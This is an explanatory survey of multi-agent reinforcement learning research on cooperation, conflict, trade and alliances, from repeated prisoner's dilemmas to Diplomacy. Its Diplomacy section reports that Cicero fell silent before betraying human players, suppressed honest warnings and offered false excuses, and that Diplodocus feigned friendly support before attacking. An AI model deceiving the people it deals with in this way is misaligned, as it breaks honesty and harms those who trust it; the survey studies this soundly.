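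Agents may also cooperate because they have learned badly, so cooperation alone doesn't show that an agent has found its best policy. In a one-shot game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, defecting always yields more. Yet agents that start with high expectations and rarely experiment can settle into mostly cooperating. This outcome disappears if they experiment more than about 29% of the time.

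### Random partners and known opponents

Learning is harder when partners keep changing. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on networks and trained them with deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks. In each interaction an agent faced a randomly chosen neighbour and saw only that neighbour's previous move. The discount factor was 0.99. With these payoffs, 0.2 is enough to make cooperation the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner.

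Son and colleagues tested 100 networks of each of three types, for 100,000 rounds each. When links were placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of the possible links existed. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which they compare to lowering the discount factor.

In another type of network, the number of links was always the same, but some runs had more of them rewired to distant agents. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when the average distance between agents was above 3.5 steps, but could exceed 90% when the distance was below 3 steps. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through short paths. But rewiring also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so the shorter paths may not be the only cause.

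In their experiments, agents could also choose partners from the whole population. When these agents saw only the opponent's last move, telling them who the opponent was significantly reduced mutual cooperation, to below 30% of interactions. A defector needs to learn only how to exploit the partner it has picked, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each defector that picks it. Seeing the opponent's last five or ten moves gave cooperators a record of behaviour that they could apply to any opponent. Mutual cooperation then rose above 50%, and knowing identities no longer made a significant difference.

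Geng and colleagues' model of reputation shows how complete such records must be. Agents judge others as good or bad by their last action, help those with good records and refuse those with bad ones. Each sees a partner's record with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Cooperation is stable only if

discount factor × q > c/b.

If help is worth five times what the helper gives up, and agents see a partner's record less than a fifth of the time, no amount of patience makes cooperation the best policy, because defectors are usually mistaken for cooperators.

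A shared environment can sometimes replace records of past behavior. In another of their models, defection by either agent lowers the benefit of cooperating from 5 to 2, and mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating at both benefit levels is then stable if the discount factor is above 1/3, even though neither agent knows what the other did. But the damage falls on everyone, and each member of a large group has less influence over it. In the group version that Geng and colleagues simulated, cooperation can be stable in groups of up to four, according to the formula.

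### Empty space and movement

In principle, agents can also escape defectors by moving away. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) placed Q-learners on a 100 by 100 grid with some empty sites. Each agent played with its immediate neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 each, a defector got between 1 and 2 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0.

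When agents could only cooperate or defect, emptier grids had more cooperators. This is weak evidence that isolation encourages cooperation, because on a grid with 10% of sites occupied, many agents had no neighbours. They received no reward for either action and chose at random, so about half of them counted as cooperators.

Mangold and colleagues then let agents choose between copying their most successful neighbour and trying to move to a random empty site nearby. Cooperation vanished under almost all conditions, surviving mainly when agents moved slowly and about 59% of sites were occupied, roughly the density at which connected clusters first span the grid. Most defectors chose to move, and fast ones entered groups of cooperators, whose members then copied them because they were more successful. When agents could also choose to stay put and change nothing, cooperation survived at densities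 where it had previously died out. The agents that stayed put surrounded those that copied, which kept the copiers from seeing how well defectors were doing.

These agents moved at random, whereas Santos and colleagues' agents specifically left defectors. Random movement helps defectors find new victims at least as much as it helps cooperators escape. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports an experiment in which people moved on grids. Movement had no noticeable effect on cooperation, and groups of cooperators dissolved within a few rounds.

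### Teaching a selfish partner

An agent can also try to influence what its partner learns. This approach, called opponent shaping, goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), in which Foerster and colleagues had agents account for how their own behaviour would change a partner's next learning step.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method that predicts the partner's actions without modeling how the partner learns. The agent estimates how the partner will respond to each action it could take, then estimates how much it would value the resulting outcome if it were in the partner's position. Adding this value to its own expected reward produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The agent normally cooperates. If the partner's actions fall far enough short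 of what the agent expects from a cooperator, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then tries cooperating again.

The new method was tested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the boundary game, so the highest total reward per round is 6. Two agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up defecting against each other, for a total of 2. When a PPO agent learned alongside an agent using the new method, their total was 5.99. The PPO agent was trained only to maximize its own reward, but its partner's responses made cooperation the best way to do that. Without the hostile policy, the new agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent 3.7.

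Punishment was less useful when the main difficulty was dividing up work. In CleanUp-Lite, two agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14. The total was 18 when a PPO agent was paired with the version that never punishes, and 16 when it was paired with the version that punishes. These are averages of five runs that varied widely, so the order is uncertain.

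The method assumes that both agents have the same available actions and similar interests, because each uses its own rewards to guess what the other wants. It also works only for two agents. With more, an agent would have to work out which one had defected and punish it without harming the others.

### A partner too strong to punish

These threats work only if the defector has something to lose. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose one agent is strong enough to get 2 per round after cooperation breaks down, instead of 1. Grim trigger deters it from defecting only if its discount factor is at least 2/3. If it can get 2.8, the threshold is about 0.91. If it can get 3 or more, nothing the partner does will make equal cooperation worthwhile. This follows from the folk theorem, since Fudenberg and Maskin point out that no equilibrium can give a player less than its reservation value.

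Cooperation may survive on terms that are worse for the weaker side. An agent that could get 3.5 alone would reject an equal deal but might accept the one in which it defects every second round and averages about 4. Its partner still gets more than it would from permanent defection. As one side grows stronger, the weaker side may therefore have to give up a growing share of the gains before the relationship breaks down.

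Repeated contact does not protect a weaker agent if a stronger one can end the game by destroying it or taking everything it could use to retaliate. The stronger agent then faces no later punishment from its partner, however much the stronger agent values the future. Only the loss of future trade or a response from others could deter it. Others could respond only if they learned what had happened and were strong enough together to act.

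## What do trained agents do when resources run short?

In the repeated games so far, every agent could directly choose to cooperate or defect. An agent gathering food in a simulated world can only move, turn and act on what is in front of it, so it also has to learn how to cooperate or defect effectively. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two games to study this. The paper calls them sequential social dilemmas because cooperation and defection are properties of an agent's whole policy rather than a single move.

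### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back a fixed number of steps after an agent takes it. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing gives no reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

The agents were deep Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99, trained for 40 million steps, and each treated the other as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit, and measured aggression by how often agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal was long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was short. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes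 in how often agents fired were almost always increases.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose half an apple grows per step and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.25 per step. Hunting down the rival takes 10 steps, in which the hunter collects nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps. The hunter gives up 2.5 apples and then gains an extra 6.25. If removal lasted only 5 steps, the hunter would gain 1.25 apples, less than it gave up. Hunting also wouldn't help if apples grew faster than two agents could pick them, because the rival would be taking nothing the hunter could use.

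Patient agents were more aggressive than impatient ones, except where apples were very abundant. In the example, at a discount factor of 0.99, an agent gives up 2.4 apples to hunt and gains 5.0, but at 0.9 it gives up 1.6 and gains only 0.8. Patience made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a partner could punish a defection later. In Gathering, an agent's policy depends only on what it currently sees, so it can't respond to what its rival did earlier.

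In Wolfpack, two agents are wolves that chase a prey animal. When either touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. The wolves captured the prey together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the radius was wider. Some pairs met up before hunting. In others, the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner before striking. Each wolf learned only from its own reward, so these alliances arose from self-interest, but the game's rules gave a larger reward for joint captures.

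Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, which had two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, probably because they helped agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was harder, whether or not it was friendly. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while hardly noticing its rival, but hitting a moving target takes practice. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is hard. This fits the earlier suggestion that better training could teach an agent both to cooperate and to steal.

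A table of payoffs wouldn't have shown this difference. Leibo and colleagues matched policies learned under friendly conditions against policies learned under hostile ones, and recorded what each earned. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, unlike a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one. Some versions of Wolfpack were also prisoner's dilemmas, while others resembled the ditch-digging game, in which the main reason to stay at home is fear that the other won't turn up.

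### A commons that can run out

In Gathering, the apples always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, designed a game where agents can destroy the supply. The chance that an apple grows on an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
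|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 10% | 10 steps |

Once agents strip a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. An agent playing alone learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover, and came close to the best possible policy. In a group, an agent that leaves an apple gives up the whole apple, but others will probably pick most of what grows as a result. If twelve agents are equally quick, it can expect only a twelfth of the benefit.

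An individual's reward doesn't show whether the group is looking after the apples, so Perolat and colleagues used four measures of the group as a whole:

- Efficiency is the total reward collected per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount, 0.75 if two agents collect 30 and 10, and about 0.08 if one of twelve agents collects everything.
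- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting over 1,000 steps scores about 500, while steady harvesting that ends at step 200 scores about 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, since a hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

The agents went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, they wandered and picked apples when they came across them. Efficiency was high because they weren't yet skilled enough to do much damage. They soon stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them no benefit. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

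After about 1,500 episodes the apples began to recover, because the agents had rediscovered the beam. They first used it when apples were very scarce, to stop a rival from taking one they could take themselves, and later used it even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. The apples had time to grow back because more agents were out of the game at any moment, leaving fewer to pick, and not because the agents had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up much lower.

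Conflict therefore helped the group, but agents fought more than was good for it. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, and found that an agent earned more by using it, however many others did. As in the boundary game, the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it, although the group earned the most in total when seven agents didn't.

The recovery also depends on how the agents learn. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with deep Q-learning, the method Perolat and colleagues used. But agents trained on the same reward with PPO, a more recent method, stripped the map and never recovered, even with much longer training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO agents get stuck because they learn only from recent experience, which no longer includes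 healthy patches once everyone is overharvesting. Deep Q-learners keep a store of older experience. If this explanation is right, the same selfish goal can lead to permanent depletion or to recovery through fighting, depending on whether the agents can still learn from older experience.

### Walls and territory

An agent that could keep everyone else out of a patch would have the same good reason as the single agent to leave some apples for later. To see if agents would learn to do this, Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents the beam. That agent took over a small part of the map, drove others away and kept the apples there growing. The other eleven had most of the map to themselves and stripped it. The agent with the beam collected more apples than they did while covering less ground.

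The agent clearly learned to monopolise the apples. It received no reward for owning territory or hitting other agents, but learned to do both because they brought it more apples. It also preserved the resource better than the agents that shared. Economists call a resource that people use up but can't keep others from using a common-pool resource. Fencing it off makes it a private good, and the agent's behaviour had a similar effect.

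The experiment gave one agent a large advantage, so Perolat and colleagues then let every agent use the beam and changed the map instead. They walled off four regions, with one entrance each in one version and three each in another, and removed the walls in a third. They kept the number and arrangement of apples the same, so differences in the results must come from the walls. Rewards were more unequal where regions were easier to guard. With a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time.

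When the walled regions were equally productive, other agents eventually caught up with the first agent to do well. In a fourth map, apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster, and the others never caught up. With three entrances or no walls, an early lead brought no lasting advantage.

These agents couldn't store apples and got the reward as soon as they picked one, so they didn't hoard in the usual sense. They also weren't shutting others out from a preference for being alone, since the agent with the beam would have gained nothing by guarding a patch that was always full. But it had no reason to welcome visitors either, because the game has no trade and no task that needs two agents.

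### Learning to barter

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game called Fruit Market in which agents can benefit from one another's presence. Apple farmers always succeed in harvesting ripe apples but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting bananas. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes.

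A successful harvest yields two fruits, so an apple farmer standing at a banana tree needs 20 steps on average to get two bananas, but can pick two apples in one step and exchange them. Even at the worst exchange rate available, three apples for one banana, the farmer gives up fruit worth 3 to get fruit worth 8. Each step of movement subtracts 0.25 from the farmer's reward, so a long walk to find a partner can reduce the gain.

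Each agent can advertise an offer such as "two apples for one banana". If a nearby agent's offer is compatible, the game swaps the fruit automatically. Johanson and colleagues trained 16 agents, half of each type, and drew ten of them for each episode of 1,000 steps. The agents started with no knowledge of trade and learned only from their own rewards. They quickly specialised in the fruit they were good at harvesting and ate mainly the other kind. After an eighth of the training, they were making about 200 exchanges per episode, mostly three apples for three bananas.

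Prices also responded to scarcity. When Johanson and colleagues doubled the number of apple trees, the usual exchange became three apples for two bananas. The game didn't force the agents to settle on this price, since they would have gained from trading at any price on offer. The agents were less responsive to demand. Making apples up to five times as rewarding for banana farmers raised neither the price of apples nor the number harvested.

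Local shortages led some agents to become merchants. On a Fruit Market map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region, agents in the neutral region bought nothing for resale as long as at least half the usual number of trees grew there. When only a tenth of the trees grew there, several agents began buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. One harvested only about 13 apples per episode but sold about 69. Scarcity made these agents more dependent on others, whereas in Gathering it made agents more likely to attack. Agents in Fruit Market cannot attack, and the merchants had fruit to sell to both of the other regions.

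That last condition matters because fruit in an agent's possession is secure, and the automatic swap prevents either side from taking the other's goods without giving up its own. Johanson and colleagues also tried replacing the offers with simpler actions that let agents drop fruit on the ground or hand it to a neighbour. Agents could then have traded by convention, but they could also have kept a partner's fruit and given nothing back. The agents almost immediately stopped using either action. Fruit Market therefore shows that selfish agents can learn to trade when they can't steal, but it doesn't show that they would choose trade over theft.

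Trade also failed to appear in several versions where it would have been profitable. Agents normally lose 1 reward per step if they haven't eaten for 30 steps, and they learn to avoid this penalty almost entirely. Yet when it was removed, almost no exchanges took place and the agents collected far less reward. The penalty had given them a reason to carry spare fruit, which they could then try offering to others. Without it, agents ate fruit as soon as they got it, and apple farmers spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas. When Johanson and colleagues made it impossible for farmers to harvest their favourite fruit, trade emerged even without the hunger penalty, but more slowly.

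The learning method also mattered. Agents trained with an older algorithm, A2C, never learned to trade in this game, and only half of the 16 ever did better than an agent that stands still and never eats. The self-sufficient agents in these experiments lived without partners because they hadn't discovered what partners could offer, not because isolation was their best policy.

### Rewarding agents for one another's success

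Trade benefits both sides at once, but some useful work mainly benefits other people. Cleanup is a larger game similar to the river-cleaning game in which Morri and colleagues tested punishment. Its river is some distance from the orchard, so whoever cleans the river leaves the apples to others. Johanson and colleagues describe an earlier study by McKee and others in which groups of people solved this problem only when they could easily track who had contributed. Ordinary selfish learning agents failed whether or not they could identify one another. The agents behaved more like people once McKee and colleagues built in a tendency to compete for a reputation for generosity.

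Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, changed the agents' goals more directly. For two agents, each one maximises

(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other's" are the discounted totals of each agent's later rewards. (The formula treats gains and losses separately.) A lower α makes the agent less selfish, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, so each agent gave its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own.

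Suppose the two agents can split a reward of 10 equally or 9 to 1. An agent with these settings values the equal split at 5, getting 9 itself at about 2.2, and getting 1 while its partner gets 9 at about 5.1. It would therefore rather take the smaller share than split the reward equally. A selfish agent would value the three outcomes at 5, 9 and 1.

Wei and colleagues compared these agents with three other kinds in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Harvest is much like the game Perolat and colleagues used. Two agents played at a time, and in this version of Cleanup half of all attempts to clean failed.

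| What each agent maximises | Cleanup: joint reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both cleaned | Harvest: joint reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| The average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Its own reward, minus a penalty for inequality | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The formula above | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

The new goal raised joint reward over selfish agents by about 160% in Cleanup and by 47% in Harvest. The Harvest figures are much less certain because they come from a single training run of each kind. When cleaning always worked in Cleanup, the advantage was smaller in one respect, since both agents cleaned in six of ten runs instead of nine.

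Selfish agents still did some useful work. In every selfish run of Cleanup, one agent cleaned and the other took most of the apples. The equality score of 0.34 means one agent got roughly five sixths of the reward. With only two agents, a cleaner can still benefit from its own work, because there will be nothing to eat if neither cleans. Self-interest therefore produced a kind of cooperation, though one very unfavorable to the cleaner.

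The agents that maximised average reward had the same goal, so they had no incentive to free-ride, yet they earned only 0.18 when 0.31 was possible. They spent almost as much time cleaning as the most successful pairs, but one agent did all of it and removed pollution less effectively. Like the farmers who never dig their ditch, they shared a goal but didn't find the best way to achieve it.

In Cleanup, greater altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness divided the work and rewards more evenly without increasing the total. In Harvest, altruism alone could prevent overharvesting. Fairness couldn't fully do so, even when Wei and colleagues made it extremely strong, because two agents that overharvest equally fast are still being fair to each other.

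### Payments and predicted rewards

Rewards that produce cooperation in one version of a game may fail in another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a method in which agents learn how much to reward one another. The method produced a high level of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but did worse when the researchers rescaled all the payoffs, even though the dilemma was the same. A penalty for inequality failed with both sets of payoffs.

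Their own method, DRIVE, adjusts the payments automatically. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The training procedure adds the lowest reply to the reporting agent's reward and makes the opposite adjustment for a neighbour that received the report.

Suppose both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. If the victim's average reward is also −3, it replies with −3, which lowers the defector's reward from 0 to −3 and raises the victim's from −3 to 0. Each agent now does better by 2 if it cooperates, whatever the other does. Doubling every payoff would double that advantage. Altmann and colleagues prove that this works for prisoner's dilemmas in general, and report that DRIVE also maintained cooperation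 in more complex games when rewards changed. They don't prove that learning agents will always reach the cooperative outcome.

Agents can't opt out of the swap because it is part of the training procedure. A selfish defector that could opt out would keep its reward of 0 and not report it. DRIVE therefore makes cooperation worthwhile for each agent much as a reliable tax authority might, whereas in the repeated games the agents' own threats had that effect.

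Caftory and colleagues, whose PPO agents never recovered from overharvesting, used a method called MARP that doesn't require anyone to design a reward for individual actions. MARP scores whole episodes by a social measure such as efficiency. A neural network then learns to predict a reward for each move an agent makes, so that better episodes have higher total predicted rewards. If the predicted rewards for two episodes total 3 and 2, for example, the network gives the first a 73% chance of being the better one. The agents still act separately on what each can see, but they maximise the predicted reward instead of the number of apples they pick.

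Agents trained this way consistently stopped overharvesting and settled into stable cooperation. One version learned from all the agents' experience in an episode together. Its network assigned a lower reward to eating an isolated apple than to eating one with four others around it, although nobody had programmed the regrowth rule into it. Another version, which learned from one agent's experience at a time, also restored cooperation, but its predicted rewards didn't show this distinction.

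The outcome depended on which measures Caftory and colleagues rewarded. When they rewarded efficiency alone, agents in the one-at-a-time version became steadily less equal. Scoring episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high in both versions, though agents at first overharvested even more than before. Adding peace or sustainability to the score likewise improved that measure without reducing efficiency. They tested MARP only in this game, using exact scores instead of human judgements.

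Every agent had the altered goal in both MARP and the experiments by Wei and colleagues. A newcomer that still cared only about its own apples could benefit from those the others left to regrow, and the others might do little to stop it. Wei and colleagues found that their altruistic agents tended not to punish free riders, even though the game let them do so at little loss to themselves.

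## Do trained agents form alliances against others?

In Cleanup and Fruit Market, cooperation increases the total available to the agents. When the total is fixed, as with the heap of grain, two agents can still gain by cooperating if there is a third agent to take from.

Alliances are difficult because each of the two agents has to rely on the other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this an alliance dilemma. It arises when two players in a larger constant-sum game face a social dilemma between themselves, given the policies of everyone else. They use "social dilemma" broadly enough to include games like digging the ditch. To find out how common these dilemmas are, they randomly generated 1,000 three-player games, with two actions per player and the same rules for all. In 54% of them, one player could put the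 other two in an alliance dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy.

### Learners that can't pair up

In a game called Matching, three players each pick heads or tails. If all three pick the same, each gets 1/3. If one picks differently, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always picks heads. The other two would do best by forming an alliance in which both pick tails, but a player that picks tails alone gets nothing, while picking heads guarantees at least 1/3. In simulations, learners ended up picking heads from every starting point except the alliance itself.

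Odd One Out reverses the payoffs, so a player that picks differently from the others takes everything. If the third player always picks heads, the other two could take turns picking tails and average 1/2 each. Even if they chose independently, they could average 3/8 each by picking heads three quarters of the time. But picking tails is never worse for either of them in a single round, so both learned to pick tails every time. This made the third player the odd one out, and it won every round.

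In Gifting, a longer game, three agents start with five chips each, in their own colours. On each turn, an agent must either give one of its chips to another agent or throw it away. The agent with the most chips at the end gets a reward of 1, and agents that tie for first place share it. A gift only helps a rival, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to throw away all their chips and get 1/3 each. Two agents that swapped chips would get 1/2 each, but the first to give might get nothing back.

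Hughes and colleagues trained three agents, each on its own reward, and the agents soon stopped giving. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied the actions of one of the other two. The copied agent learned to give, and the pair tied for first place. Self-interested learning was therefore enough to maintain an alliance with a partner certain to reciprocate, but two learning agents didn't come to reciprocate each other's giving.

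### Contracts between learners

Next, Hughes and colleagues let agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner and propose an action for each of the two. If two agents' proposals matched, both had to carry them out. When two agents could make contracts and the third couldn't, the two consistently tied for first place and the third got nothing. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair, and agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

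Hughes and colleagues compare the increased flow of chips to economic growth, though they warn that the game is only a toy. The comparison is misleading in one respect. The total reward was still 1, so contracts made two agents better off entirely at the third's expense.

The agents could also learn to keep contracts when the game only punished them for breaking one. An agent had six turns to fulfill a contract and lost 1 if it failed. Learning was harder because inexperienced agents act almost at random and break most of their contracts, so they learn to sign none. To counter this, the game sometimes made pairs of agents offer randomly chosen contracts during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away and later discovered contracts to exchange gifts. Two-agent alliances formed again, but with fewer gifts than before, probably because agents sometimes broke their contracts.

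### A stake in others during training

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed what agents experienced in training instead of using contracts, which need someone to enforce them. Before each game, the training program randomly divided the agents into groups and gave each agent a random stake in its group's rewards. Some groups had only one member, whose reward was entirely its own. The agents saw only noisy estimates of these stakes, and one agent's estimates could be much more accurate than another's.

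The first test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 2 and lowers its partner's by 4, so an agent does better to cooperate if it gives its partner's reward more than a third of the total weight. An agent that doesn't know how much its partner cares has to judge by what the partner does. With two agents, half of the training games gave neither agent any stake in the other's reward, but the agents couldn't be sure which games these were. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator made cooperation worthwhile.

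Baker tested the agents without the stakes or the noise. Agents that had trained on the ordinary selfish game always defected, even though the chance of another round in training was 90%, well above the 50% that grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation. Agents that had trained with random stakes mostly cooperated with each other, and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

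The agents learned to reciprocate only when they had unequal information. When both received the same noisy estimates, they learned to defect. When their estimates differed but were equally noisy, they cooperated, but often let an agent that always defected exploit them. Reciprocity also never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it for certain, so sharing rewards was not enough to teach them when to stop cooperating.

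Agents also developed a rough sense of reputation. In a version with three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. If an agent had only watched a newcomer play others, it was much more likely to defect against the newcomer when the newcomer had been defecting. In a harder test, an agent cooperated with a partner, watched that partner play a constant defector, and then played both. In the best runs, it cooperated with its old partner up to 60% more than with the defector. Agents did much better at this if they had often played against older versions of themselves in training, which gave them more varied opponents to judge.

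In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen agent gains 1. An agent that leaves its partner for a new one can earn 3 in that round, while the abandoned partner loses 2. Selfishly trained agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random stakes formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole game, though with five agents at least one is always left out.

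Agents have a stronger motive to exclude others in a physical simulation called Oasis. Three agents each lose one unit of health per step, and the only food source restores 2.1 to 2.7 units per step in total, enough for two. Agents can attack one another, and one that dies loses 100 points and is out of play for 100 steps. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfishly trained agents. When agents were trained with random stakes and uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had allied to keep it from the food. These agents also died less often overall. Agents trained in fixed teams of two against one earned more, so the alliances were still imperfect.

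The agents in these tests formed alliances without having a stake in each other, but they had needed such stakes in training to discover how to reciprocate. Selfish agents failed under two different learning methods. Hughes and colleagues used A2C, the algorithm that never discovered trade in Fruit Market, and Baker used PPO.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players, representing European powers before the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres, and a player wins by controlling more than half of them. Before each turn they negotiate in private, then all reveal their orders at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so two players can capture a territory that neither could take alone. Players are free to break their promises. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out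 that players have to form coalitions even though the game is zero-sum.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without negotiating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. They added a procedure for making agreements about the next turn. In one version, two players could agree not to attack each other, and in another, they could agree on exact orders for all their units. An agent simulated what might happen with and without each deal, and looked for deals that balanced the gains to both sides.

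When agreements were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent players if they could agree on exact orders, and up to 1.56 times as often if they could only agree on peace. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators. As in Gifting, negotiators gained only the wins that the players left out lost, so if all seven players negotiated, each would again win a seventh of the games on average.

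Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their agreements. A cheating agent assumed its partner would keep the agreement and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements, so communication alone made honest agents easier to exploit.

Some agents defended themselves by refusing to negotiate with a cheat for the rest of the game. Others punished the cheat by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's. Such an agent would accept a fall in its own chance from 20% to 17% if that cut the cheat's from 25% to 15%. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the advantage of cheating, and punishment worked better still. When punishers outnumbered cheats, a cheat won much less often than a punisher.

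A more careful cheat could still gain a little. Kramár and colleagues tuned one to choose the best time to break an agreement when playing against six punishers. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and waited until the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. In the peace version, games in which it cheated lasted 101 turns on average, and it first cheated around turn 82. It won about 53% of those games. But it cheated in few games, so overall it won only 1.7% more often than a punisher, or roughly 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%.

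Kramár and colleagues built punishment into the punishers' goals, so the agents didn't learn it themselves. Punishing also reduces an agent's own chance of winning, so an agent that aims only to win might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is close to an equilibrium but not in one. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could give agents more reason to cooperate.

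### Alliances with people

Human allies are harder to satisfy than copies of the same program. An agent that learns only by playing itself can become unbeatable in a two-player constant-sum game, but in Diplomacy it may learn habits that put off human partners. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe how Meta dealt with this in Cicero, an agent it introduced in 2022, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained a language model on 12.9 million messages from human games. A separate planning program predicted everyone's moves and chose Cicero's, and the language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. The planner learned partly by playing itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

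Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know it was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

Cicero achieved this while being largely honest. However, in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that it usually stopped messaging players it was about to betray. A filter blocked messages that would hurt its position, as an honest warning would have. Afterwards it often apologised for not having seen a message in time, an excuse it had presumably picked up from human games. Players tended to forgive it the first time.

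Cicero's planner considered how messages affected the current turn, but didn't model how they might affect a relationship later. So its ability to maintain alliances probably owed much to the human games it learned from. Its tactics may also have mattered more than its diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Wongkamjan and others that attributes Cicero's success mainly to better strategy.

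Agents can also propose alliances without words. Zijlstra also played Diplodocus, a Meta agent for the version of Diplomacy that forbids talking. In one game it entered one of his home territories, normally an act of war, but repeatedly ordered its units to support his for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer to work together and relaxed his defences, and it immediately launched a crippling attack. This is one player's memory of one game, but it illustrates how an agent can learn to send friendly signals because they help it betray other players.

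### Language models at the same table

Later systems have surpassed Cicero in the version of Diplomacy without talking. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model trained specifically for the game did so with 1.5% as much data. Recent work on the version with negotiation has mostly tested language models against one another, so it doesn't show whether they would do better than Cicero with human allies.

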